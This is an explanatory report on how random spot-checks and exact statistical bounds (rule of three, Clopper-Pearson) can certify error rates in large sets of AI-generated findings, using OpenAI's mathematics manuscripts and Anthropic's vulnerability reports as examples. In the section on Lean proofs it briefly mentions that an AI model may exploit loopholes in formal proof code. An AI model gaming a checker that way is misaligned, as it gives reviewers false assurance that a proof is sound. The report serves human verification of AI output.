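# Statistical guarantees from random spot-checks of machine-generated findings

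## What a random spot-check is and the terms it uses

A random spot-check judges a large collection of items from a small random sample. Experts thoroughly check a few hundred randomly chosen items, and the number of errors they find is used to calculate a claim about the whole collection, for example that at most 1% of the items are wrong. The claim can be wrong because the sample may miss bad items by chance. Whoever designs the check decides beforehand what chance of a wrong claim to accept.

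The methods date from the 1920s, when the American engineer Harold Dodge and others worked out how a factory could accept or reject a whole shipment of parts after testing a few of them. Quality engineers call this acceptance sampling. Medical statisticians came to much the same arithmetic when they asked how common a complication of a new drug could still be if none of 1,500 patients had suffered it. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) applied such methods to the labels that people attach to text and images for training machine-learning systems. They observe that labeling projects usually check a small subset and seldom give a reason for its size.

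### More findings than people can check

AI systems now produce some kinds of findings much faster than experts can check them. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

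Software security has the same problem on a larger scale. The AI company Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the security flaws that its Claude models find in open-source programs. On 2 November 2026 it showed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic describes human review as the "rate limiting step". In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the speed of the work now depended on verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than on finding them.

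Computers can do part of the checking. Many of OpenAI's proofs come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. But a specialist still has to judge whether the formal statement being proved means what mathematicians intended. Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much specialists had to read for ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The machine-checked proofs came to 20.6 megabytes, and the statements that a specialist must read came to only 55.6 kilobytes. But those statements contained 218 definitions written for them instead of ones that mathematicians had already vetted, and four weeks after publication experts were still disputing whether one of the ten formal versions expressed the intended result.

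From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a machine has written 10,000 findings and an expert needs ten hours to check each one properly. Checking them all would take 100,000 hours, or 50 years for one person who works 2,000 hours a year. Checking 300 would take 3,000 hours, which a team of three could finish in six months. The practical question is what those 300 checks would justify claiming about all 10,000 findings.

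### The terms, on a list short enough to count

The 10,000 findings make up the *list*, which is the fixed, complete set that a claim is about. (In quality control, this is called a "lot".) The *error rate* is the share of items on the list that are wrong under an agreed definition of "wrong". The *tolerable error rate* is the highest error rate that the users of the findings will accept.

In a smaller example, the list has 20 items, of which 2 are wrong. The error rate is 10%, but the checker does not know that and has time for only five checks. We assume for now that the checker recognises every error on sight. The checker writes the numbers 1 to 20 on slips of paper, mixes them in a hat and draws five. This gives a *uniform random sample*, meaning every set of five items has the same chance of being drawn.

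The five checks have about a 55% chance of missing both errors, in which case the checker finds nothing wrong with a list on which a tenth of the items are wrong. There are 15,504 different sets of five that could be drawn from the hat, and 8,568 of them contain neither wrong item, so the chance is 8,568/15,504. A quicker calculation uses the 15 items left in the hat, since the checker misses both errors exactly when both are among them. One wrong item is there with probability 15/20, and given that, the other is there with probability 14/19. The product is again about 55%.

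A clean sample is still worth something, because it would be a surprising result if the list were bad enough. The same counting works for any number of wrong items:

| Wrong items among the 20 | Chance that 5 random checks miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 4 | 28% |
| 6 | 13% |
| 8 | 5.1% |
| 9 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 1.6% |

Suppose a checker draws five items at random from a list of 20 and finds no errors. The checker decides to rule out any number of wrong items that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Nine wrong items in the list would do so 3.0% of the time, so the checker rules out nine or more. Eight would do so 5.1% of the time, so the checker can't rule out eight. The *upper bound* is the highest error rate still compatible with the sample. Here it is 8 out of 20, so the checker can claim only that at most 40% of the items are wrong.

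The 5% cut-off corresponds to a *confidence level* of 95%, which describes how the method performs over many draws. If a thousand checkers each drew their own five items from a list of 20 with nine wrong, about 30 of them would get a clean sample and wrongly conclude that at most eight items are wrong. The others would find at least one error, and the method would give them a correct bound of nine or more. The method therefore succeeds 97% of the time on this list and at least 95% of the time on any list of 20. Klie and colleagues define confidence in the same long-run way. A real checker has only one sample and cannot tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

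The percentages above hold only if the checker picks the five items at random. If the checker had picked the five that looked most interesting or were easiest to check, the 15,504 possible sets would no longer be equally likely. The same is true if the checker uses software to look for suspicious items, though that may be an excellent way to find and repair errors. Klie and colleagues point out that a sample gathered this way can give a biased picture of the error rate, and they recommend random sampling for estimating it. In the flaw-finding example above, reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they examined, but Anthropic gives priority to flaws of high and critical severity, so the confirmation rate for the 31,590 unreviewed candidates could be noticeably higher or lower.

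### Why the number of checks matters more than the fraction

If 300 random checks of the 10,000 findings turn up no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is almost the same as it would be if the list had 10 million findings. The checks cover 3% of the smaller list but only 0.003% of the larger one, a fraction that most people at first think is too small to show much.

| Findings on the list | Random checks, all clean | Share of the list checked | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Wrong findings still possible |
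|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3% | 62% | 62 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 0.97% | 97 |
| 10,000,000 | 300 | 0.003% | 0.99% | about 99,400 |

To see why, suppose that exactly 1% of the findings are wrong. On either list, the first check has a 1% chance of hitting an error, and each of the other 299 checks has very nearly the same chance. On the list of 10 million, the chance that every check misses is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9%. On the shorter list it is 4.7%, and the two differ only because checkers do not put items back. Each correct finding they remove leaves the wrong ones slightly more concentrated, so the chance of a hit rises from 1% on the first check to 1.03% by the 300th. A shortcut known as the rule of three does not depend on the length of the list. It sets the bound at 3 divided by the number of clean checks, which is 1% here.

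In the row for 100 findings, 3% is only three checks. Even if all three are clean, most of the list could still be wrong. Checking 3% of every list therefore gives very weak evidence about short lists and wastes labour on long ones. For 10 million findings, it would take 300,000 checks, or three million hours.

Many people find this hard to accept. In *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, the mathematician John D. Cook explained the rule of three with the example of proofreading a book. A reader objected that 200 clean pages would then be as informative about an encyclopedia as about a 400-page novel. Cook replied that the rule puts an upper limit on the chance that a page has a typo, whereas the expected number of typos grows with the size of the book. The last column of the table shows the same thing. Someone who will use one finding at a time can work with the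 rate, but someone who is responsible for every wrong finding in 10 million has to plan for up to 99,400 of them.

The length of the list does matter once the sample is a large part of it, and Klie and colleagues cite a tenth as the usual rule of thumb. If the 200 clean pages are a random half of the novel's 400, the bound is 4 pages, or 1.0%, compared with about 1.5% for a long encyclopedia, so checking half of the novel lowers the bound by only about a third.

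The same intuition appears in arguments about AI. In 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe software flaws. Tom's Hardware objected, in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, that the company had extrapolated from 198 manual reviews. In about 90% of those reviews, expert contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating. The sample size is a weak objection, because a uniform random sample of 198 reports would estimate the rate of agreement to within about five percentage points, however many thousands of reports there were. A better question is how Anthropic chose the 198 reports.

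### Claims about the list, the machine and a single finding

After 300 clean checks, the owner of the 10,000 findings might be tempted to say any of these things:

- At most 0.97% of the findings on this list are wrong.
- This machine gets less than 1% of its findings wrong.
- Finding number 4,217 is 99% certain to be right.

Random sampling directly supports only the claim about the list, at 95% confidence. The calculation relies only on the draw having given every finding on the list the same chance of selection. Without a random draw, even this claim needs further support. For example, in May 2026 Anthropic had 6,202 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview rated as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all of them from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 and confirmed that rating for 1,094, or 62.4%. The company therefore projected nearly 3,900 genuine flaws of that severity. The sample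 is more than large enough, and the projection is sound if the other 4,450 flaws resemble the ones reviewers examined. A random draw would have ensured that resemblance to within a small margin.

A claim about the machine covers findings it has not yet produced as well as those on the list. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), distinguished enumerative studies from analytic ones on this basis. An enumerative study estimates how many units of an existing collection belong to some class, as when a buyer needs a fair price for an inventory. Deciding whether to publish the 10,000 findings takes only this kind of study. An analytic study guides action on the process that will make future products, and Deming's examples include tests of drugs and of varieties of wheat. Deciding whether to rely on the machine next year requires an analytic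 study, and even a complete check of all 10,000 findings would not be enough. By then the developer may have updated the model, or users may be setting it harder problems. Assuming that conditions will stay the same requires knowledge of the machine and how people use it, so it is safer to draw a new sample from next year's findings.

The error rate of the list is an average over easy and hard findings, so it may be a poor guide to whether a particular finding is wrong. It is a fair guide to the risk if someone picks a finding at random, but people seldom choose which findings to read and build on that way. They choose the surprising ones, where errors may well be more common. Suppose the list contains 97 wrong findings, all among the 100 most surprising. The error rate is 0.97%, exactly at the bound, but a reader who studies only those 100 will find that 97 are wrong. Anyone who means to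 rely on a particular finding still has to spend the ten hours checking it.

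## Defining the list, the unit and what counts as an error

A claim that at most 1% of the findings are wrong has no definite meaning until someone writes down which findings it covers, what counts as one finding, and what makes a finding wrong. The people running the check need to do this before they draw the sample. After seeing the results, they can often make a bad sample look clean by deciding that a mistake was too small to count or that the finding never belonged on the list.

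Within days of the release of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, between 0.14% and 2.4% of them were known to be wrong, depending on what counted as a wrong manuscript.

### Fixing the list at a date

OpenAI published the manuscripts in a public repository, an online folder whose contents it can change at any time. It announced from the start that it would add more computer-checked versions as it obtained them. The three withdrawals shortened the list from 722 items on 6 October to 719 on 7 October. Anyone who checks a sample in November has to say whether the claim covers the papers as first posted or as later corrected. Either is possible because OpenAI is keeping every earlier version public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

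If a checker finds an error in a sampled paper and OpenAI repairs it the next day, the paper still counts as wrong. It represents unsampled papers with errors that nobody has found or repaired, so counting it as correct would understate the error rate among unsampled papers. For the same reason, the owner of the 10,000 findings may delete weak ones before freezing the list but not after the draw.

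The list should be a file with one numbered line per item. Totals in news reports are not a substitute. OpenAI's announcement gives no totals, and the reports that do give them describe the smaller number differently. Retraction Watch counts 372 problems, while Constantin counts 372 families of results.

What was left off the list also matters. According to Constantin, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on fewer than a tenth of them. A sample of the published papers gives no information about the model's work on the other problems. A low error rate could mean that the model rarely makes mistakes or that someone had already filtered out its weaker attempts.

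### Choosing the unit

An item on the list could be a family of results, a paper, or a single claim within a paper. A family contains 1.9 papers on average, but the number varies by field. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 73 papers in 40 families for theoretical computer science and 50 papers in 37 families for combinatorics. If a family counts as wrong whenever any of its papers is wrong, larger families have more chances to be wrong.

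The error rates per claim and per paper can differ more widely. Suppose each of the 722 papers makes 20 claims that someone might use, and 72 of these 14,440 claims are false. The error rate per claim is 0.5%. If every false claim is in a different paper, 72 papers (10%) contain an error. If the false claims are in as few papers as possible, four papers (0.6%) contain one. Estimating the rate per paper from the rate per claim therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

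The best unit is usually whatever people will accept or reject as a whole. For a journal editor this is a paper, and for a mathematician who needs one lemma it is that lemma. The unit also needs clear boundaries, which papers have because they are already separate files. Claims are harder to separate, and two experts may disagree about whether a page of argument contains three or five. A smaller unit may also save less work than expected, because an expert often has to read most of a paper to judge one claim in it.

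### Results that depend on one another

Retraction Watch reported that the sign error behind the three withdrawals invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the two others relied on. Someone studying how often the machine makes mistakes would count this as one error, but someone who wants to use the results should count three wrong papers, because none of the three proves its intended result.

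Counting all three also makes the problem easier to detect. If experts check 100 of the 722 papers at random, they have a 14% chance of drawing the paper with the sign error and a 36% chance of drawing at least one of the three. But the 36% applies only if a checker who draws a dependent paper also examines the construction it borrows, since otherwise the checker will find nothing wrong. The instructions must therefore specify how far back to check. A workable rule is to verify anything borrowed from another item on the list and to accept results from the established literature.

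Papers in the same family need not depend on one another. One of OpenAI's families contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard certain problems are to solve even approximately. According to *OpenAI Math Collection*, the family also includes direct proofs of several well-known consequences of the conjecture, based on older established results. These proofs would still be valid if the proof of the conjecture failed.

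The upper bound from a random sample remains valid when errors are linked, because it relies only on random selection. Linked errors do matter when someone combines several findings, as the calculation of a tolerable error rate below will show.

### Deciding what counts as an error

Besides withdrawing three manuscripts, OpenAI revised 14 others. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and an update to one outdated citation, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Few people would call a paper wrong because of an old citation. A proof with a gap that the author later fills is harder to classify, because the theorem was true but the original paper had not proved it.

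The table below applies different definitions to the same events. All the rates are minimums, because they include only the errors that were found in the first days.

| Unit | Counts as wrong if | Number wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper (722) | it contains the sign error itself | 1 | 0.14% |
| Paper (722) | OpenAI withdrew it | 3 | 0.42% |
| Paper (722) | OpenAI withdrew or revised it | 17 | 2.4% |
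| Family (372) | it includes a withdrawn paper | 1 to 3 | 0.27% to 0.81% |

The family row gives a range because the three withdrawn papers could belong to one family or to as many as three.

A mathematical result can be correct and still have other faults. After OpenAI released an earlier set of results in August 2026, Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that an international group of mathematicians published in June 2026, lists missing attribution and unreliable results as separate risks, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. A prize committee should count missing attribution as an error, but an engineer who only needs a theorem to be true can ignore it.

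For the papers in OpenAI's release, a usable definition might be: "A paper is wrong if its main theorem, as stated on 6 October, is false, or if its proof has a gap that a specialist cannot fill within one working day." The one-day limit is arbitrary, but putting it in writing is better than letting each checker choose their own.

Even with a good definition, some verdicts will be doubtful. In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review. PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success* reports that experts thought at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct, but that another attempt, which had at first seemed correct, was not.

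The plan should therefore name who decides, and by when. For example, two experts could judge each sampled item separately, with a third settling disagreements within a month. Any item still undecided at the deadline should count as wrong. This may overstate the error rate, but it keeps the upper bound valid. Dropping undecided items would be worse, since the items experts struggle to judge may well be the most likely to contain mistakes. If 298 of 300 sampled findings are correct and two are undecided, counting those two as wrong gives an upper bound of about 2% instead of 1%.

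### Separate lists for computer-checked papers

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), by the mathematician Thomas Hales, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A computer-checked proof in Lean is a formal proof in this sense. About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with some Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

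That is roughly 325 papers with Lean code and 397 without. The withdrawn papers are 0.76% of those without code, compared with 0.42% of the whole release. Suppose instead that 20 of the 397 papers are wrong and none of the 325 are. The combined list then has an error rate of 2.8%, which is within a tolerable rate of 3%, but someone who relies on the papers without code faces an error rate of 5%. The combined rate would also change whenever OpenAI added or removed papers of one kind, even if the error rate of each kind stayed the same.

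The two kinds of paper also need different checks. An expert has to go through the argument of an ordinary proof, but for a formal proof mainly has to judge the formal statement and confirm that the code proves it. Xena recommends several tests before anyone trusts Lean code written by an AI, because a model may exploit loopholes and Lean has had a bug that affected its reliability. By 12 November nobody had systematically run these tests on OpenAI's release.

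It is safer to put a paper on the computer-checked list only if its Lean code proves the paper's main theorem, and to put all other papers on the unchecked list. TheHigherGeometer (2026), in a post on the social network Mathstodon, quotes the Xena blog's finding that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers sets out to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main result in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper. The catalogue on Fortnow's website can mislead in the same way, because it marks whole families of papers, not individual papers, as having a Lean version.

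Splitting the release this way adds work, because each list needs its own sample. It is worth doing when people will use the two kinds of paper differently, or when the two kinds probably have very different error rates.

### Deriving the tolerable error rate

The tolerable error rate should depend on what the findings are for. People often pick 1% or 5% instead because the numbers are familiar.

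The simplest method starts with the total number of wrong items, which is the error rate multiplied by the length of the list. An error rate of 1% means about seven wrong papers among OpenAI's 722 and 100 wrong findings among the 10,000. Suppose each wrong finding wastes 1,000 hours of its users' time on average, because they build on it for months before noticing. One hundred wrong findings would then waste 100,000 hours, the same time it would take to check the whole list at ten hours per finding. If the error rate is above 1%, checking everything takes less time than the errors would waste, assuming the checks catch them all. So 1% is the most the owner should tolerate. In general, this break-even rate is the time needed to check one item divided by the time wasted by one error.

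A much stricter limit on the error rate applies when a conclusion depends on many findings all being right. Suppose it rests on 100 findings, fails if any is wrong, and has to be right with 95% probability. If each finding is independently wrong with probability *p*, the chance that all 100 are right is (1 − *p*)^100, which equals 0.95 when *p* is about 0.05%. The last column of the table shows the result if *p* is 1% instead.

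| Findings that must all be right | Highest chance of error allowed for each | Chance the conclusion is right if each has a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.051% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.0051% | 0.004% |

On the list of 10,000, a rate of 0.05% allows only five wrong findings. To check this limit, suppose someone picks the 100 findings at random. Each of the five wrong ones has a 1% chance of being picked, so the chance of missing them all is about 0.99 to the fifth power, or 95.1%. With six wrong findings it would be 94.1%, which is below the required 95%. A clean sample of 300 is far too small to show that the list has only five wrong findings, and a later section gives the number of checks needed.

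The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but the sign error in OpenAI's release shows that they may not be. In the extreme case, all 100 findings rest on one lemma and are right or wrong together. Each could then have a 5% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion would still have a 95% chance of being right. The chance that at least one finding is wrong can never exceed the sum of their separate chances, so a limit of 0.05% per finding keeps the conclusion at least 95% likely to be right, however the errors are linked.

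Other uses can tolerate more errors. If a researcher calculates an average from 100 machine-coded records, one wrong record will usually change the result only slightly. The acceptable error rate then depends on how far the errors could move the average, and may be a few percent.

### Grading errors by severity

An outdated citation and a false theorem both add one to a simple count of errors. One remedy is to define grades of severity and give each its own tolerable error rate. Factory inspectors have long sorted defects into critical, major and minor ones. For the 10,000 findings, the grades might look like this:

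| Grade | Meaning | Tolerable error rate | Findings allowed on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The conclusion is false, or its support has a flaw that nobody can repair | 0.1% | 10 |
| Major | The conclusion holds only after a repair or an added assumption | 1% | 100 |
| Minor | A slip that does not affect the conclusion | 10% | 1,000 |

A finding with several errors takes the grade of the worst one. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew would be graded critical, since the company says it withdraws a paper only when it can't repair the error, as 金融界 reported. The 14 revised papers would mostly be graded major or minor. The strictest grade largely determines how many checks are needed overall, because a lower tolerable error rate requires more checks.

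Checkers should grade an error by its consequences, however trivial it looks. A single wrong sign, for example, invalidated three papers. Grading leaves more room for disagreement than marking findings right or wrong, so the plan should include worked examples of each grade.

Even within one grade, a count gives every error equal weight. Suppose two lists of 10,000 findings each contain ten critical errors, a rate of 0.1%. Nobody has used any of the wrong findings on the first list, but a hospital has based its dosing rules on one from the second. A random sample of 300 findings would probably miss that error, because it has only a 3% chance of including any particular finding.

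The owner can often tell in advance which findings would do the most damage if wrong, such as those that many other findings or people's safety depend on. These should go on a separate short list, and experts should check every one. The random sample can then cover the rest, where a count of errors is a more reasonable measure of harm.

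## What a sample with no errors, or only a few, shows

After experts check a random sample, what the owner can claim depends on how many findings they checked and how many were wrong. The simplest case is a sample with no errors. We still assume that the experts recognise every error they examine, and now also that the owner fixed the sample size in advance.

### Deriving the rule of three

Suppose a share *p* of a very long list is wrong. One random check misses the errors with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^n. This chance shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which it has shrunk to 5%:

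(1 − *p*)^n = 0.05

Taking the *n*th root of both sides gives 1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/n), so the exact bound is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 checks, 0.05^(1/300) is 0.99006 and the bound is 0.99%.

The rule of three comes from taking natural logarithms of the first equation instead, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

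| Clean checks (n) | Exact bound | 3/n | 3/(n + 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 25.6% |
| 30 | 9.50% | 10% | 9.46% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 0.994% |

The rule of three always gives a bound slightly higher than the exact one, which is the safe direction. The variant in the last column comes from Richard Browne's letter in Browne and Eddings (2002), a pair of letters about *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. This variant is within about 1% of the exact bound for any sample of three or more, though it can fall slightly below it.

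Browne's letter also mistakenly gives the exact bound as 1 − 0.95^(1/n), with 0.95 where 0.05 should be. The mistake is easy to make, and the reply to the letter corrected it. One of Cook's readers asked why 0.95 would be wrong. For 300 checks, it gives a bound of 0.017%, or fewer than two wrong findings in 10,000. A list with that error rate would produce a clean sample 95% of the time, so a clean sample is no reason to think the list is any better. But a clean sample does not rule out much worse lists, and an upper bound has to allow for the worst list that could still plausibly have produced the sample.

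The constant 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up, because 5% is one in 20. For 90% confidence the constant is ln 10, or 2.3, and for 99% it is ln 100, or 4.6. After 300 clean checks, the bounds are 0.76% at 90% confidence, 0.99% at 95% and 1.52% at 99%.

Statistical software may use yet another constant. Many programs report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance that the true rate is above the interval and a 2.5% chance that it is below. When a sample has no errors, the interval starts at zero and the true rate can't be below it, so the interval actually has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains. The constant is then 3.7, and 300 clean checks give an upper limit of 1.22%. Selecting a one-sided 95% limit in the software gives the bound used in this report.

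James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule of three to doctors' attention in 1983. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series included a blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, which is what the rule gives for a series of 25 patients. One report had called keyhole surgery "the method of choice" for appendicitis, and Eypasch and colleagues considered such statements premature or even irresponsible when they rest on a single series.

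### The exact bound for a finite list

For a finite list, the exact bound comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of errors in a sample drawn without putting items back. If *D* of the *N* findings on the list are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none of them is

C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the calculation that gave 8,568/15,504 for the hat with 20 slips of paper.

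For the 10,000 findings, 9,700 of which nobody checked, the quicker method from the same example multiplies 9,700/10,000 by 9,699/9,999 and so on, with one fraction for each wrong finding. The chance of a clean sample is 5.14% if 97 findings are wrong and 4.98% if 98 are. Because the chance falls below 5% at 98, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 97 wrong findings, or 0.97% of the list. At 90% confidence the bound is 75, and at 99% it is 150.

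A shortcut is to multiply the exact bound for a very long list, 0.9936%, by the average number of findings left across the draws. The list has 10,000 findings left at the first draw and 9,701 at the last, which averages 9,850.5, so the result is 97.9, which rounds down to 97. In general the multiplier is *N* − (*n* − 1)/2. The shortcut also gives the right answers for the 20 slips of paper (8) and the 400-page novel (4). A result very close to a whole number needs the full calculation.

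### Samples that contain errors

Another of Cook's readers asked whether finding one typo in 20 pages lowers the rule's figure from 3/20, or 15%, to 1/20, or 5%. It doesn't, because 3/20 is an upper bound on the typo rate, while 1/20 is an estimate of it. Finding one typo rather than none raises the natural estimate from zero to 5% and the exact upper bound from 14% to 22%.

The statisticians Clopper and Pearson published the method for this in 1934. It rules out every error rate at which a sample this good or better would occur less than 5% of the time. If the sample has one error, "this good or better" means one error or none, so the bound is the *p* that solves

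(1 − *p*)^n + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(n−1) = 0.05

The first term is the chance of a clean sample, and the second is the chance of exactly one error, which could be at any of *n* positions. Each further error adds another term. The spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) solves these equations and gives the exact bound for *k* errors in *n* checks.

As with the rule of three, dividing a constant by *n* is a good approximation when the error rate is low:

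| Errors in 300 checks | Share of sample wrong | Constant to divide by n | Clopper-Pearson bound | Most wrong findings possible on the list of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0 | 0.99% | 97 |
| 1 | 0.33% | 4.7 | 1.57% | 155 |
| 2 | 0.67% | 6.3 | 2.08% | 206 |
| 3 | 1.00% | 7.8 | 2.56% | 254 |

The last column comes from the hypergeometric distribution, by the same reasoning as for a clean sample. The first error adds 58 to the number of wrong findings the owner has to allow for, and the third adds 48. The ratio of the bound to the observed share falls from nearly five after one error to about 1.7 after ten, when the constant is 17.0.

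### Why the usual margin of error fails

Most people who have taken a statistics course know a different formula, the one behind the margin of error in opinion polls. If a share *q* of the sample is wrong, the 95% interval is

*q* ± 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

This assumes that the possible sample results roughly follow a symmetrical bell curve, which the central limit theorem justifies for large samples. It works well when a poll finds that 45% of 1,000 voters support a party. When errors are rare, though, the possible results cluster near zero and are far from symmetrical.

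The formula clearly fails when 300 checks find no errors. *q* and the margin are then both zero, which would mean that the whole list is certainly correct. With one error, the one-sided version of the formula, which uses 1.645 in place of 1.96, gives an upper bound of 0.88%. That is lower than the 0.99% that the exact method gives for no errors.

Suppose 150 of the 10,000 findings are wrong, a rate of 1.5%. The one-sided formula gives an upper limit of 0% for a clean sample, 0.88% for one error and 1.44% for two, so the limit is too low whenever the checkers find two errors or fewer. This happens in 17% of samples, although the limit is meant to be too low in at most 5%. The exact method's limit is too low only for a clean sample, which happens in 1% of samples.

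Researchers who test language models often use the same formula on small sets of questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions, with the model's true accuracy drawn evenly from 0 to 100%. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. This figure averages over all accuracies, most of them far from 0 or 100%, so it understates the problem for a list with very few errors.

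Bowyer and colleagues chose not to name a sample size above which the formula is safe. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) concluded in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the common textbook rules of this kind "cannot be trusted". Spot-checks have little need for such a rule, because the exact bound takes no more effort.

Bowyer and colleagues do not recommend the Clopper-Pearson method either, because they consider its intervals wider than necessary. They prefer the Wilson interval, a better approximation from 1927, or a Bayesian interval. Their goal is an interval that is right 95% of the time on average. A certificate has to be right at least 95% of the time whatever the true error rate is, and the Wilson method doesn't guarantee that. Used as a one-sided 95% limit, it gives 0.89% after 300 clean checks. If the true rate on a long list were just above that, 6.8% of samples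 would be clean, and each of those would lead to a false claim. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that the rule of three follows from the Clopper-Pearson limit and from none of the other popular methods of this type. For certifying a list, the Clopper-Pearson guarantee seems worth the extra width.

### After the errors found have been corrected

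Suppose the 300 checks turn up two errors and the machine's owner corrects both. They still count as errors in the calculation, because they are evidence of uncorrected errors among the other 9,700 findings. The bound of 97, which assumes a sample with no errors, therefore does not apply.

The check showed, at 95% confidence, that the list contained at most 206 wrong findings. Correcting the two found in the sample lowers that limit to 204. Any that remain are among the 9,700 unchecked findings, so the error rate is at most 2.04% for the whole corrected list and 2.10% for the unchecked part. The second figure applies to anyone who uses only unchecked findings.

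Treating a repaired sample as clean is a worse mistake when the checkers found more errors. If they found ten, the original list could contain about 550 wrong findings. Repairing those ten could still leave about 540, more than five times what the owner would claim by treating the repaired sample as clean.

Errors in the sample can be more useful as clues to other errors. If both come from the same misuse of a theorem, the owner can search the whole list for that theorem and repair every misuse. This may remove most of the remaining errors, but the original sample can't show how many it removed. The owner can subtract each confirmed repair from 206, as long as the search and repairs introduce no new errors. To claim a larger improvement, the owner needs a fresh random sample from the repaired list.

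### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes how the method performs over many draws, but people easily mistake it for the probability that this particular list has at most 97 wrong findings.

To see the difference, imagine a company with 1,000 lists of 10,000 findings each. 900 of the lists have 150 wrong findings each, and the other 100 have only 10 each. Experts check 300 random findings from every list. They find no errors in the samples from about 9 of the lists with 150 wrong findings and about 74 of the lists with 10. The company announces that each of these 83 lists has at most 97 wrong findings, which is false for 9 of them, or 11%.

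The guarantee still holds. Every other list had at least one error in its sample, so its bound was correct at 155 or more. Only 9 of the 1,000 bounds are too low, well under the permitted 5%. But for a customer who sees only the lists with clean samples, 11% of the bounds are too low. If 900 of the lists had been good and 100 bad, only about one clean sample in 660 would have been misleading. The chance that a given clean sample misleads depends on how common bad lists are, and the sample contains no information about that.

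In his half of Browne and Eddings, Wesley Eddings suggests a way to read the result without referring to repeated draws. It compares the probability of the sample under each possible error rate with its probability under the rate that makes it most likely. A clean sample is certain if the list has no errors but has a probability of only 5% if the error rate is at the 95% bound, which makes it 20 times less likely. Eddings gives 8 and 32 as the usual cut-offs for this ratio. After 300 clean checks, they would put the bound at 0.69% and 1.15% respectively.

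After 300 clean checks, the 95% upper bound of 1% applies to the true error rate, so it doesn't limit the next 300 checks to 3 errors with the same confidence. Even if the true rate were exactly 1%, a second sample could easily contain 4 or 5 errors by chance. Suppose the two samples together contain four errors. Each is equally likely to be in either sample, so the chance that all four are in the second is about 1/16, or 6.25%, which is above 5%. With five errors, the chance falls to about 3%, which is below 5%. Tuyl and colleagues therefore propose a "Rule of Four" for the number of errors in a second sample of the same size.

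### The Bayesian alternative

A company that advertises the accuracy of its database would like to say there is a 95% probability that fewer than 5% of the records are wrong. *Item-by-item sampling for promotional purposes* (Spencer and Kevan de Lopez, 2017) points out that a confidence interval cannot support this wording, as the example of the 1,000 lists also shows. Bayesian statistics can support it, but only if someone states how probable each number of wrong records was before the check.

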